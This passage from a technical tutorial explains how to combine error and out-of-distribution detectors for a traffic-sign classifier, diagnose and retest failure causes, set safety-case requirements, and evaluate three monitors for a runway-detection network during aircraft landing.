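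### Combining a filter and a wrapper

With two detectors, developers can flag a prediction when either one raises an alarm, or only when both do. Suppose a filter and a wrapper each independently flag half of the 400 errors and 5% of the 9,600 correct predictions.

| Rule | Errors flagged | False alarms | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 200 | 480 | 2.1% |
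| Either flags | 300 | 936 | 1.1% |
| Both flag | 100 | 24 | 3.0% |

The "either" rule suits a system in which missed errors are dangerous and the response to an alarm causes little disruption, such as waiting for a closer picture of the sign. If the response is more disruptive, such as handing control to the driver, the "both" rule is a better fit. To compare the "either" rule fairly with the filter alone, developers should set both thresholds so that each detector flags fewer predictions. If each flags about 2.5% of correct predictions, the two together flag about 5%.

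Real detectors are rarely independent. If the wrapper uses the classifier's features, it may miss the same 200 errors as the filter, and the "either" rule would then add only false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes that the "either" rule helps when monitors miss different errors, and the "both" rule helps when they raise different false alarms.

Developers can check this by counting how often the alarms overlap. *ReAP* (2026) did so for a robot control model with two monitors, one that predicts failures and one that recognises them from camera images. In one run, the "either" rule caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while the "both" rule caught 41 with 6.

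*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) also used the "either" rule for robots, partly because there were no recorded failures from which to learn each detector's weight. Its combined detector caught 96% of failures with a false alarm rate of 14%. In the worst case, the combined false alarm rate under this rule is the sum of the two detectors' rates.

A third option is to add the two kinds of evidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule that rejects an input when

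(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − s) + c_out / r > c_in

Here s is the estimated probability that the prediction is correct, and r is how common such an input is among familiar data divided by how common it is among outliers. The penalty is c_in for rejecting a familiar input, c_out for accepting an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a wrong prediction.

Suppose c_in is 0.05 and c_out is 0.25. If the input is perfectly familiar, the rule flags predictions with s below 0.93. If the prediction is fully certain, it flags inputs with r below 5. A sign with s = 0.95 and r = 8 passes both limits, but the rule flags it because its total, 0.066, exceeds 0.05. The rule can catch predictions that are slightly doubtful in both respects if developers can estimate r, which usually requires outliers.

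### Sorting labelled cases

To learn why the classifier fails, developers need correct labels for some images. They should label accepted predictions as well as flagged ones, because confident errors on familiar-looking signs raise no alarm. In the 10,000-prediction example, labelling 500 flagged predictions would reveal about 147 errors, while labelling 500 accepted ones would reveal about 11. Those 11 may include faults that the detector cannot find.

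*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) presents the closest published method, which sorts uncertain predictions by comparing their features with those of labelled examples. It classes an input as out-of-distribution if it is far from all training examples, as a boundary case if it is close to correctly classified examples of a different class, and as a likely misclassification if it is close to earlier errors. On a set of clear digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, precision and recall were above 0.91 for all three groups. The method may be less accurate on traffic signs, which are much harder to tell from one another than clothing is from digits.

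Sun and colleagues start from predictions that an uncertainty score has already flagged, so they leave out confident errors. To include these, developers can sort labelled cases by correctness, confidence, and the distance between the image's features and those of the training images of the predicted sign. They might call a prediction "unsure" if its confidence is below the threshold, and "far" if its distance is greater than that of 95% of correct held-out predictions.

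| Prediction | Confidence | Features | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Confident | Far | Missing data, or an input outside the operating domain | Compare with the domain, then add data |
| Wrong | Unsure | Near | Ambiguous image or insufficient learning | Ask several people to read it, then train longer |
| Wrong | Confident | Near | Erroneous learning | Inspect and correct labels, vary the background |
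| Right | Unsure | Near | Underconfidence | Compare confidence with accuracy, weaken regularisation |
| Right | Either | Far | Harmless novelty | Label more images of the same kind |

These causes are only hypotheses, since several faults can produce the same pattern. When an input is far from the training data, a wrong prediction made with low confidence probably has the same cause as one made with high confidence, but a confidence filter already catches the low-confidence one.

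### Checking each cause

If the classifier is confidently wrong about an image far from its training data, developers should first ask whether the image belongs to the operating domain. A Chinese sign is outside a European car's domain, so the detector only has to flag it. For a rare European sign, developers can collect more images, retrain the classifier and test it on new examples. If they can't collect enough images, they can narrow the domain, which Hodge and colleagues describe as the usual response to weakly covered areas.

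When the classifier is wrong and unsure about a picture that is near its training data, several people should label that picture. If they disagree, the picture is ambiguous and the car needs a closer one. If they easily agree, longer training or a larger network may help. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* similarly recommends repeated labels and loss functions that tolerate wrong labels when the data is ambiguous, and a larger model when the current one is too simple for its task.

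A confident wrong prediction on an image near the training data suggests that the classifier learned a false relation. Developers can look up the most similar training images and correct any wrong labels. If the labels are right, they can edit the background of the misclassified image. If replacing the trees behind a roadworks sign with buildings changes the answer from "deer" to "roadworks", the classifier probably relies on the trees. Developers can fix this by adding images of roadworks signs in front of trees and deer signs in front of buildings to the training set.

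One correct prediction with low confidence does not prove underconfidence, so developers have to compare mean confidence with accuracy over many predictions of that sign. If mean confidence is 0.70 but 97% of the predictions are correct, they can train the classifier longer, use less weight decay or label smoothing, or fit a temperature for that sign.

One correct reading through a new camera lens doesn't prove that the lens is harmless. Even if the classifier correctly reads all 59 of 59 different signs through it, the upper bound on its error rate at δ = 0.05 is still 5%. Developers need enough correct readings before they train the detector to accept images from this lens.

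### Retesting on fresh data

Developers should make one change at a time and predict its effect. If a shortcut caused the errors on roadworks signs, adding new training pictures should reduce errors on those signs when they stand in front of trees, without increasing errors elsewhere.

The retest needs pictures of physical signs that developers did not use to find or repair the fault. Developers choose a group to repair because the classifier did badly on it, and some of those errors may have been due to chance, so the error rate could fall on the next sample even without a repair.

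A large improvement is easy to confirm. If the classifier used to misread 90% of roadworks signs in front of trees, 20 new signs are enough to show that most of the problem is gone. But if the error rate falls only from 4% to 2%, developers need about 1,100 images before the repair and 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Before the retest, they must also refit the detector to the retrained classifier and choose a new detection threshold.

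### Requirements in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what each component must do to prevent them. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

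For the traffic-sign classifier, we might require the detector to accept at least 95% of correct predictions, flag at least half of the errors, and keep the upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions below 3%. If the figures from the example with 10,000 predictions came from fresh images, the bound would be 2.4% at δ = 0.05, so the detector would pass. Important signs and conditions would need their own requirements.

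A car that meets such a requirement can still be unsafe. Hodge and colleagues warn that a system which works correctly 99% of the time can cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. If the car in the example reads 50 signs an hour, it still acts on about one misreading an hour. The danger depends on which sign it misreads and whether a map or another sensor corrects the error. Reading a 50 km/h limit as 80 could cause a crash, while misreading a parking sign probably would not.

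The safety case must also stay valid once the car is on the road. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over different periods, because some changes are sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and others are slow, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot. An alarm may require human intervention, a safe fallback or retraining. A blurred sign and an unknown sign may need different responses, so one alarm for both may not be enough. If developers retrain the classifier, they must update the safety case.

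A system may handle an unfamiliar input safely, but its safety case covers only the intended operating domain. An alarm for an input outside that domain can therefore be justified even when the classifier's answer was right.

### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested a combination of monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed its outline too inaccurately or reported a false one.

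Their first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the operating domain, for example no more than three nautical miles from the runway. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. Both run before the network. The third checks whether the network's logits fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The system uses the "either" rule, rejecting an image if any monitor raises an alarm.

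The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, except for the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Logits | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

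Together the three monitors flagged 48% of the errors, while each alone flagged between 20% and 23%, so Dario and colleagues consider them complementary. But together the monitors also rejected so many correct results that the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The logit monitor alone achieved most of that reduction while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

The classifier was hardly more likely to make errors on images that the first two monitors flagged than on the average image. This matters less for the position monitor, because its task is to keep the system inside the domain that the safety case covers. The image monitor is harder to justify on these results, although it was more useful on images that the researchers had corrupted.

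With the mildest level of random noise, the network failed on 32% of images. The image monitor caught all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8% of all images. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the image and logit monitors together caught only 29% of the errors. The four image properties evidently changed much more under noise than under this kind of blur, so a monitor's result on one corruption does not reliably predict its result on another.

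Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for deployment in a safety-critical system.
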